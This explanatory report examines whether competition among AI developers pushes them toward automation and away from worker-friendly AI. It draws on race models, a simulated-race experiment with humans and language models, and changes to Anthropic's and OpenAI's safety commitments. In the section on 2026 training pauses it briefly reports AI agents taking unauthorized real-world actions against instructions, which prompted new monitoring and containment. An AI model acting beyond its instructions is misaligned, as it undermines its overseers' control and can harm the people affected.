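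Gan's figures describe a scenario, not measurements of the real industry. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing developers use half their computing power for research. The estimated effect of the contest also depends on the order in which the two forces are removed. Removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if it is removed first, but only 39 percent if it is removed after the other force.

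Staff might persuade a developer to hold back alone. In Gan's scenario, a developer that does so cuts research from 50 percent of its computing power to almost nothing. Its two rivals cut their share only to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what the common rule would achieve.

Restraint by one developer might do more for workers than this suggests. Any developer can cause a catastrophe, however cautious the others are. But an Assistant sold by one developer can help the mechanics who use it whatever other developers do, at least until a rival's Automator takes over the market.

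### Where the models conflict

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that shared danger does not restrain a race. If a disaster would hurt both competitors equally whoever caused it, the same harm appears in a player's payoff for going first and for waiting. It cancels out when the player compares the two, leaving only the prize for being first. Tan calls the conditions in which players deploy AGI despite an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that this region grows as the possible disaster gets worse.

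Tan's result depends heavily on the assumptions that second place is worth almost nothing and that the rival will accelerate whatever the firm does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can cause its rival to stop by stopping first, so its own choice affects the danger. Tan contrasts the result with an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose before the race begins and mutual restraint can last if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

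This dispute affects how well a developer's safety record predicts its treatment of workers. If Tan is right, a developer in the middle of a race is no more careful about a shared disaster than about other people's wages, so its safety record is a fair guide. If Fudenberg and Koh or Gan are right, self-interest gives a developer a reason to protect safety that it doesn't have for protecting workers. Safety promises would then be easier to keep than promises to workers, and a developer that breaks them is unlikely to treat workers any better.

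The models also differ on how the number of competitors affects the danger. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra teams raise the danger in most cases. In the main version of Gan's model, each developer races harder as rivals join. Two developers each put 11 percent of their computing power into research, three put in 50 percent, and four reach the 95 percent ceiling. But Polborn (2025) found in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* that additional players make competitors less reckless, and that the main danger comes from having at least two. In the paper Polborn co-wrote a year later, spreading resources over more firms speeds up the race.

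The contest above shows how such results can coexist. With a prize of 2, five developers put a total of 1.6 units into racing, compared with 1 unit for two developers. If each newcomer brings its own unit of resources, 68 percent of the five units is left for workers. If the five developers must share the original pair's two units, racing uses 80 percent and leaves 20 percent for workers. In this model, a new AI company that raises fresh money therefore leaves a larger share for workers than one that hires away a rival's staff and competes for the same chips. Neither case covers what happens if the newcomers also reduce the profits from worker-friendly products.

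Findings on information also appear to conflict, but they concern different kinds of information. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing rivals' capability makes a race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is close behind has more reason to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh find that seeing a rival stop usually makes the race safer, although when trust is moderate, faster detection can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

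### How people behave in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a race of this kind. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each player represented a company and faced one competitor. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and also paid more in that round. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

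The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Each round earned a player at most 2.4 points. A winner who had chosen Unsafe could later suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

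| Maximum risk of a setback | Players analysed | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but they found no such difference. A player's appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict Unsafe choices either. People in the 10 percent group chose Unsafe more often than the other groups, by a small to moderate margin (0.34 and 0.32 standard deviations). However, the researchers added that group later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. The groups may therefore have differed in more than the risk they faced.

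The clearest pattern came from unplanned analyses. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if their opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round as if the opponent had chosen Safe. This fits the idea that cutting corners spreads between competitors.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with about 26 percent lower odds of choosing Unsafe, but this result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again rose slightly with the player's lead. Players who fell behind may have raced harder, but the experiment doesn't firmly establish this.

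More importantly for the squeeze argument, no participants developed technology without a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the Unsafe play came from competition and how much from the higher pay for each Unsafe round. The setback also fell only on the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment does not test whether people give up others' welfare more readily than their own safety.

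Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the game again with seven language models as players, using the same rules and payoffs. Over the first five rounds, the human players had chosen Unsafe 56 percent of the time. GPT-5-nano chose it 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

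It is unclear how far these choices reflect an understanding of the race. In a separate test, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the game only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. Telling a model that its company's executive was cautious or bold also changed its rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

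Pham and colleagues also tried races with three, four and five players, using two of the models. As the number of players rose, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither model's rate rose steadily with more competitors, but the payoffs also changed with the number of players, so these races don't cleanly test the theories about market size. Little can be inferred from the results about human executives, but they weaken any claim that the payoffs of a race determine what its players do.

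### What the models leave out about real companies

Most of these models have a single winner or a single prize. Real developers release one AI system after another, and customers can switch or use several at once. If coming second is still profitable, there is less to gain from being first, and a developer has more to spend on other aims. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is about rival states, argues that people may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* argues that a very simple safety model produces a race because of unrealistic assumptions, and then removes some of them.

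A single-round model of the race leaves out how an advantage can grow. A developer with the best AI model may attract more customers, money and researchers, and use them to build the next one. A small sacrifice today could then reduce the developer's winnings in later years as well as this year. A developer that expects the winner to take everything will also behave as if the prize were enormous, even if the market turns out to have room for several companies.

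Gan's model also leaves out revenue from serving customers during the race, so every chip a developer moves away from research only weakens its position. Real companies sell products to pay for research, so a profitable tool for aircraft mechanics could help fund the next flagship model instead of delaying it. This would mean a higher value of a in the contest. Whether worker-friendly products earn that much depends on customers and investors rather than on the race itself.

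Building worker-friendly AI may also divert fewer resources from the race than the models assume, because it can share its underlying technology with automation. A default setting that prompts a person for their judgement before the software acts needs little computing power, but training a model from the start to strengthen human experts, with its own data and tests, could need a great deal. A race puts far more pressure on the second kind of project, which is also the kind that could change a developer's direction.

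Finally, each company in the models is a single decision-maker with one set of goals. Its engineers' wishes, including any concern for workers, affect the contest only if they change how much the company values the work or how much it can produce.

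## Whether developers keep costly promises when rivals advance

Safety promises are the best available test of whether real developers will accept falling behind for the sake of another goal. Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote down what they would do if their models became dangerous, before they knew how much they would have to give up or how close their rivals would be. If falling behind harms developers as much as assumed in the squeeze argument, we would expect these promises to have weakened as competition grew.

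### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind from an AI company. The policy covers catastrophic risks, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic (2026) describes the original as a series of if-then commitments that required the company to introduce stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of capability. The policy called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely open, because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

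In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic committed to stop developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next capability level. Pausing would have put Anthropic at a disadvantage, because its rivals could keep training in the meantime.

The pledge allowed exceptions from the start. Under the first version, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was advancing so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, made exceptions much easier to justify. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection, and it would then also press the US government to regulate. The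 pledge therefore depended on rivals' behaviour well before Anthropic dropped it, although Williams and Freund note that many people thought it was binding and that the company failed to correct them.

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 safeguards that had come due for the relevant models, including classifiers that screen requests and answers for dangerous content about chemical and biological weapons. It later said it had managed this alone and at reasonable cost. But it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in May 2025. In the policy's public change log, Anthropic (2026) records that it amended the policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats ASL-3 security must withstand. The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called the revision minor.

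### What Anthropic removed and added in 2026

Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026.

| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if the required safeguards aren't ready | No commitment to pause |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Required, subject to the escape clause | Required whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft of models by states | A commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
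| AI that automates AI research | A written case that risks are acceptable, once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | A higher threshold, at which Anthropic pursues goals from its own roadmap |
| Reporting on risk | Mainly reports on individual models | A report on overall risk every three to six months, covering some unreleased models |
| Future safety work | Broad standards, with few details | A public roadmap of specific but non-binding goals |
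| A rival with better safeguards | No general commitment to match them | A serious effort to match them if the cost is comparable |

Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could weaken if rivals did less. Under the new policy, it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them only if other companies do so or if it has a clear lead. In the race models, too, how cautious a developer can be depends on the size of its lead.

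Anthropic changed the research threshold just as its models were approaching the old one. On 10 February, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace an entry-level researcher, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped that threshold. Anthropic kept some of the analysis, since it had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for each new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. But it had replaced a requirement to show that risks were acceptable with a commitment to report on them.

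Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's new policy, mainly because it dropped the pause. They came to see it more favourably because they had never thought a pause likely and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and that Anthropic largely grades its own work.

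The next three versions brought smaller changes. In version 3.1, released in April, Anthropic clarified that the research threshold means AI doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity, and that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. That freedom is much weaker than the old pledge, which was meant to apply even when a pause was unwelcome. Version 3.2 allowed the trust that elects most of the company's board to request outside reviews of the risk reports, and required the trust to approve the reviewers. In May, version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 followed in July and was still in force on 2 December, when Anthropic (2026) last updated the policy's web page.

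The company crossed the research threshold that autumn. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic told investors that it had "met this threshold". Anthropic based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. It did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold. Under version 3.0, crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to pursue its roadmap goals but does not require it to stop training.

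### How far competition explains the change

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic attributes the rewrite to three problems that reinforced one another. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high, and slower laboratory trials gave unclear results. Second, governments had acted slowly and were prioritizing competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to introduce some safeguards for more capable models alone. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

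Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put more emphasis on rivals. Kaplan told TIME, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*, that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Kaplan's explanation is more direct than the announcement, but it doesn't contradict the policy. Williams and Freund identify competition as the policy's main justification. Anthropic argues in the policy that if it slowed down while others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead and the company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

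Without rivals, Anthropic would have the same ambiguous biology tests, but it could wait for the laboratory trials to finish before training a more powerful model. It still couldn't protect its models against the best state hackers, but it could delay building models that needed such protection. The three published problems explain why the old promise became hard to keep, and competition helps explain why Anthropic dropped the pause instead of preparing to use it.

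But a developer without rivals would also have reasons not to pause. It would still have investors, large bills for chips and customers waiting for better models, and its leaders might believe that delay would deprive people of medical advances. Anthropic's old policy also had a design flaw. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Competitors make that incentive stronger, but it would exist without them.

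Executives' explanations also deserve some skepticism, because blaming reckless rivals is more flattering than admitting that a pause would cost too much revenue. Anthropic has not published the internal deliberations that would show how much each reason mattered. Kaplan's remarks are good evidence that competition was part of the reason, but they don't show that Anthropic would have kept the pledge if its rivals had been further behind.

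Enterprise AI World's headline links the change to threats from the US Department of Defense, but the fact that the two events overlapped is weak evidence of a connection. The department objected to limits on how it could use Claude. The policy governs when Anthropic may train and release models, so Anthropic could have satisfied the department without changing it.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

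OpenAI's equivalent framework has a clause about competitors that resembles Anthropic's old escape clause. OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause in particular.

The full text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is stricter than that sentence suggests. To lower its own safeguards, the company must first rigorously confirm that a rival has released or developed such a system. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. Finally, it must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. OpenAI says this last condition is meant to avoid "a race to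 the bottom on safety".

The conditions on risk and relative protection are easier to meet when rivals are more careless. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95 percent of attempts to misuse a model, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks only 20 percent. Most people who want to misuse AI will turn to the rival. OpenAI could then argue that blocking only 50 percent would add little to overall risk and still leave it more protective than its competitor. If several developers had the same clause, the least careful company in the market would influence the standards of all of them.

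The clause shows that in April 2025 OpenAI already expected competition to make its safeguards harder to maintain, and that it wanted a way to respond. The clause only permits OpenAI to lower safeguards and doesn't show that it has done so. The company would also have to announce the change, which could damage its reputation.

### The end of OpenAI's profit cap

Later that year OpenAI removed a limit on what investors could earn from it. OpenAI had started in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. By 2019 it estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, far more than it could raise from donations, so it created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. Investors and employees could receive profits up to a cap, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

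In December 2024, OpenAI (2024) said it wanted to change the arrangement because investors were willing to provide the money it needed but wanted conventional shares. It judged how much it would need from the hundreds of billions of dollars that major companies were investing in AI. Altman was more explicit about competition in a May 2025 letter to staff, which OpenAI (2025) published. He wrote that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies".

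The company completed the change on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all its owners now hold ordinary stock. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held 26 percent, Microsoft about 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent. The Foundation will receive significant additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

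Removing the profit cap matters for workers because it was OpenAI's most concrete rule for sharing the gains from AGI. Once investors had reached their limit, every further dollar of profit would have gone to the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that exists to benefit humanity. Now that investors hold ordinary stock and the Foundation has a 26 percent stake, it gets 26 cents of each additional dollar paid out to shareholders, not counting any extra shares it may receive. The Foundation may still become very rich, and its current stake may be worth more than its old claim, since profits might never have reached the cap. But if AI proves as profitable as the company hopes, investors will keep much more of the money than they would have under the cap.

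Competition appears to be a stronger cause here than in Anthropic's case, because Altman directly linked the cap's removal to the number of AGI companies. But OpenAI would have needed a lot of money even with fewer rivals, since it had concluded by 2019 that more capable models would require much more computing power.

OpenAI kept another part of its original structure, the nonprofit's control of the business. The December 2024 plan would have given control to the new for-profit company while the nonprofit pursued charitable work. By May 2025 the board had decided to leave the nonprofit in control. It said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Both attorneys general had legal authority over the nonprofit and were involved in the restructuring. Legal oversight may therefore have protected the nonprofit's control, though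 investors may also have cared less about control than about the cap on their returns.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

While Anthropic was weakening its pause pledge, it was defending another commitment, with serious consequences for the company. It had been the first AI company with clearance to work on the Pentagon's classified networks. It sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions, according to The Next Web's October 2026 report on the resulting court case. Anthropic did not give way, and the Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's timeline of the company's year.

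Anthropic challenged the decision in court. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but in September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in November that the majority had accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

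OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February 2026, as the government was moving against Anthropic. In its published account, OpenAI said that the department could use the company's models for "all lawful purposes" on classified networks, but that the agreement ruled out using them for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. However, the contract language on weapons applied where law, regulation or the department's policy already required human control. After criticism, OpenAI added more explicit wording against the surveillance of Americans. Its stated limits resembled Anthropic's, but the agreement relied more on existing law and on OpenAI's technical controls.

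The dispute is evidence against a strong version of the squeeze argument. Anthropic knew a rival could replace it and still accepted a serious conflict with a powerful customer. The conflict did not ruin the company, which completed the largest initial public offering on record in November.

However, these limits restricted what one customer could do with finished models. Anthropic lost sales and political goodwill over them but didn't have to delay training its next model. A pause would have directly affected its position against rivals. The outcome also shows that one company's refusal may change little for other people. Anthropic kept Claude within its limits, but the Pentagon obtained a frontier model from a competitor. If Anthropic refused to sell the Automator, an airline could likewise look for another supplier.

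### Pauses in training during 2026

Both companies also slowed some of their work in 2026, despite Kaplan's view in February that stopping would help nobody. The first pauses followed incidents in which AI agents took real-world actions against instructions. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic paused some training environments while it improved its monitoring and containment. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and product teams stopped developing new features. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had also announced a training pause, and that some in the industry credited a recent letter from AI company staff.

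Those pauses were reactions to visible failures, which threatened the companies' own interests as well as the public. The delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November is a better test, because Amodei said no incident had caused it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement. Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

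Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing the frontier to alignment and other safety projects. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that, as an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones.

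Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project's response, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), uses the group's model to estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is much shorter than six weeks mainly because Anthropic is delaying one training run while its other research continues. It can still improve its methods during the delay, so the model it starts training in January may be better than the one it would have started in November.

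Lifland expects the 14-day wait to matter more if Anthropic applies it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research. In that case, Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the arrival of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

Both Amodei's description and Lifland's estimate can be right. A late release could cost Anthropic weeks of sales even if it hardly changes when the most dangerous systems arrive. But a delay that hardly slows progress is a weak test of whether a developer will give up its place in the race. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was part of a normal cycle, in which Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and was ready to use its chips for later stages of training. Another replied that, after such a public statement, someone inside Anthropic would probably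 expose a fake pause.

Anthropic was also in a strong position when it made the announcement. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. One day's trading can't show what investors thought of the delay, particularly in such a new stock, but there was no sign that it hurt the share price.

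In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the delay, Amodei (2026) calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic will extend the delay if safety work is not far enough along by January. A longer delay during which a rival released a better model would be a harder test of the company's willingness to fall behind.

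### What these cases imply for workers

No frontier developer has made a comparable binding promise about jobs. OpenAI's statements about tools that "augment and elevate people" set no threshold for harm to workers and require no action if the harm occurs. To copy the structure of Anthropic's original policy, a developer would have to promise, for example, that if good evidence showed a product was reducing pay in a skilled occupation, it would stop selling the product for that work until it found a remedy.

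The problems Anthropic described would probably be even worse for such a promise. A developer can test a model's knowledge of biology before release, but the effect on aircraft mechanics' pay depends on what airlines do over several years. Developers can learn little about who has lost a job from records of how people use Claude. The developer would spend a long time in the kind of uncertainty that made Anthropic's safety thresholds hard to apply. If it then withdrew the product, customers could switch to a rival, as the Pentagon did.

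A developer also has less self-interest in keeping a promise about jobs than one about safety, because a catastrophe would hurt it far more than other people's lost wages would. If Anthropic couldn't sustain an open-ended pledge to pause for safety, a similar pledge to protect mechanics' pay seems less likely to last.

Developers may be more likely to keep narrower promises. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards, which it had the means to implement, and its limits on military use, which didn't slow its research. A comparable promise to workers might be to keep offering the Assistant, to have software prompt a person for their judgement by default, or to forbid customers from using a model to monitor staff constantly. None of these would require a developer to delay its next flagship model, but they also wouldn't stop it from building and selling the Automator.

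Competition could even help to spread such practices. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices persuaded them to join. Amodei says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. If enough sought-after researchers chose employers by how they treated workers' expertise, developers would have a commercial reason to compete on that treatment. Amodei's evidence is Anthropic's experience with responsible practices in general, and nobody has shown that recruitment can spread a practice that gives up the profits of automation.

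These cases come from only two companies, and they are known because they made news. Developers that quietly keep or drop modest promises attract little attention. According to Williams and Freund, 11 other companies have adopted safety frameworks since Anthropic published its own. Comparing how all the frameworks changed as rivals advanced would be a better test of the premise, but it would still test only promises about safety.

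## Why AI that replaces work attracts more investment than AI that assists it

A developer that promised to build AI for workers would lose little money if such AI earned as much as automation, so the squeeze argument depends on it earning less, or on developers and their customers expecting it to. Acemoglu and colleagues find this puzzling, because a tool that helps staff produce more should also raise their employer's profits. One explanation they find compelling is market failure, in which a company's most profitable choice is not the best one for the whole economy. They treat the firms that buy AI separately from the developers that sell it because their incentives differ.

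### What an employer gains by replacing a worker

Managers may choose automation even when worker-friendly tools would raise productivity more, because they also want to depend less on their staff. If a company is in conflict with a union, automation strengthens the company's position in pay talks and may eventually weaken the union. A tool that makes union members more productive has the opposite effect, because the company then needs them more.

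Companies without unions can have a similar motive when their staff earn worker rents, meaning pay above what they could earn elsewhere. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a firm with a very profitable product that depends on its staff's specialised knowledge. Those workers can demand a share of the profits. If the firm buys a machine that makes them easier to replace, more of that share goes to managers and shareholders. The economists cite research by Acemoglu and Restrepo as evidence that firms do aim automation at tasks with high rents, and that this lowers workers' earnings.

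An invented example shows how rents can lead a firm to choose the less productive technology. A worker produces goods worth 100, earns 60 and could earn 40 elsewhere. The firm can buy an assistive tool for 5, which raises output to 115 and the worker's pay to 65. Or it can buy a machine for 45, which produces goods worth 95 without the worker.

| | No new technology | Assistive tool | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
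| Output | 100 | 115 | 95 |
| Cost of the technology | 0 | 5 | 45 |
| Pay from this firm | 60 | 65 | 0 |
| Firm's profit | 40 | 45 | 50 |
| Worker's rent | 20 | 25 | 0 |
| Profit plus rent | 60 | 70 | 50 |

The firm buys the machine because it earns a profit of 50 with the machine and 45 with the assistive tool. The last row shows the sum of the firm's profit and the worker's rent. This sum equals output minus the cost of the technology and, if the firm employs the worker, minus the 40 that the worker could earn elsewhere. It is 70 with the assistive tool but only 50 with the machine, which is less than the 60 from changing nothing.

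The firm chooses the machine because of the rent. If the worker earned 40 with or without the tool, the firm would make 70 with the tool and 50 with the machine, so it would buy the tool. The worker could also save the job by accepting slightly less than 60. The firm would then make more with the tool than with the machine, and the worker would still earn almost 20 more than elsewhere. But the firm may expect the worker to ask for a raise later, when switching to a machine has become harder. The market fails here only if the worker and the firm can't make a lasting deal.

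Managers can also reduce rents without replacing anyone. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that managers have less need to motivate staff through generosity if software enforces compliance. They describe how Teleperformance, a call centre company, used AI in Colombia to analyse live video and sound from workers' homes. The software logged workers as idle if they didn't touch the keyboard or mouse for a set time, and sent managers screenshots when it detected someone eating at their desk or looking at a phone. Some of what firms spend on workplace AI therefore pays for monitoring, which neither automates a task nor helps anyone do it.

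### Why developers supply automation

An employer's wish to capture rents affects what a developer can charge. Suppose it costs the developer 5 to supply the assistive tool in the example and 45 to supply the machine. The firm currently makes a profit of 40. If only one of the products were for sale, the firm would pay at most 10 for the tool or 55 for the machine, so the developer could make up to 5 on the tool and up to 10 on the machine. If the worker earned no rent, the developer could make up to 10 on the tool and would lose money on the machine.

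Developers may also neglect assistive tools because they mistakenly think customers care only about cutting costs. Acemoglu and colleagues, who suggest this explanation, would expect the market to correct such a mistake eventually.

Existing business models could delay that correction. According to the economists, the leading AI companies have become good at building automation software and selling it to large businesses, and some may fear that worker-friendly products would reduce those sales. Start-ups that build on these companies' platforms, or hope to sell their technology to them, face similar pressure. Assistive tools may also need years of investment when automation is already on the market. Workers can add to the problem if they don't want to learn the new skills a tool requires.

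A tool for electricians needs data from electrical work and must handle unusual faults reliably, whereas a developer can sell one general-purpose model to every industry. MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI doesn’t just happen. Companies need to act* lists this technical mismatch among three barriers to pro-worker AI that a panel of researchers discussed. Another was the appeal of artificial general intelligence, which Acemoglu called "the enemy of pro-worker AI" because it draws attention away from systems designed around people.

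Belief in AGI also affects investment. A company that expects AGI within a few years has little reason to spend those years building a tool for aircraft mechanics. In February 2026, Acemoglu and colleagues doubted that AGI was anywhere near, but developers invest according to their own forecasts. Some in the industry go further, such as the start-up Mechanize, which calls full automation inevitable.

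Rents and customer demand would push a developer toward automation whatever its staff believed. But developers may neglect assistive tools partly because their researchers regard AGI as the highest goal. If so, a change in those beliefs could lead developers to build more assistive tools even if competition stayed the same. This explanation therefore fits the squeeze argument less well than the others.

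### The Turing trap

*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) made a similar argument before ChatGPT appeared. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test a machine's intelligence by whether it can convincingly imitate a human. Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, argues that three groups have too much incentive to use AI to imitate people and too little to use it to extend what people can do.

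Technologists like to copy human abilities because they know the tasks are possible and useful, while worthwhile tasks that neither people nor machines have done before are harder to think of. Business leaders find it easier to use a machine for an existing task than to reorganise the company around a new one, and they can easily measure the savings. Labour is the biggest cost for almost every company, and many investors prefer businesses that can grow without hiring. Policymakers also encourage replacement by taxing labour more heavily than capital. In 2021, the top federal tax rate in the United States was 37 percent on wages and 20 percent on long-term capital gains.

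People with knowledge that a business needs can demand higher pay and a say in decisions. Once that knowledge is built into a machine, the machine's owner no longer needs them. A government could still share out the wealth that machines produce, but the recipients would have little bargaining power if those in control later decided to keep it. So the loss of rents in the example above could also make it harder for workers to change the direction of technology afterwards.

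Brynjolfsson doesn't think automating work creates more value than assisting it. If engineers had automated all the work of ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, clay pots and horse-drawn carts, but living standards and health far below today's. Amazon made its fortune by changing how people find and buy books, and would have gained little by putting robot cashiers in ordinary bookshops.

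If this is right, investors who invest heavily in automation are missing better opportunities. Brynjolfsson's account of business incentives explains why they might miss them for a while, since labour savings are quick and easy to measure. It doesn't show that they will keep missing them after a rival has made a fortune from a new kind of product.

### What agents can earn

Prices for AI agents give a rough idea of the money at stake. Developers charge business customers by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, so an agent that works on a task for hours brings in more money than a chatbot that answers a question. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that a task in its general test of AI models cost an average of $3.26 with GPT-6 Astra and $7.63 with Claude Fable 5.1. A programming task cost $7.09 with GPT-6 Astra working as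 an agent.

Larger jobs can bring in more revenue. The Remote Labor Index is a benchmark built from real freelance projects, for which people charged a median of $200 and an average of about $633. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that helped create the benchmark, tested newer models in 2026 with a spending limit of $50 a project for most models and $150 for Claude Fable 5. Average bills may have been lower than these limits, but the limits show that an agent's fee can be a large fraction of what a person would charge.

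Competition is pushing these prices down. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20 percent below GPT-6 Astra, released about two months earlier. GPT-6.2 Sol roughly matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15 percent of the cost per task. A developer may therefore need to sell many more tasks to keep its revenue steady.

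Prices don't show how much developers earn from agents in total, or how much remains after they pay for computing power. Their overall sales don't separate automation from assistance either, because a customer can use the same subscription for both. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come mainly from fields where advanced AI brings a high return, not from the whole economy. They don't say how much of it would come from replacing people.

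### How benchmarks turn demand into research targets

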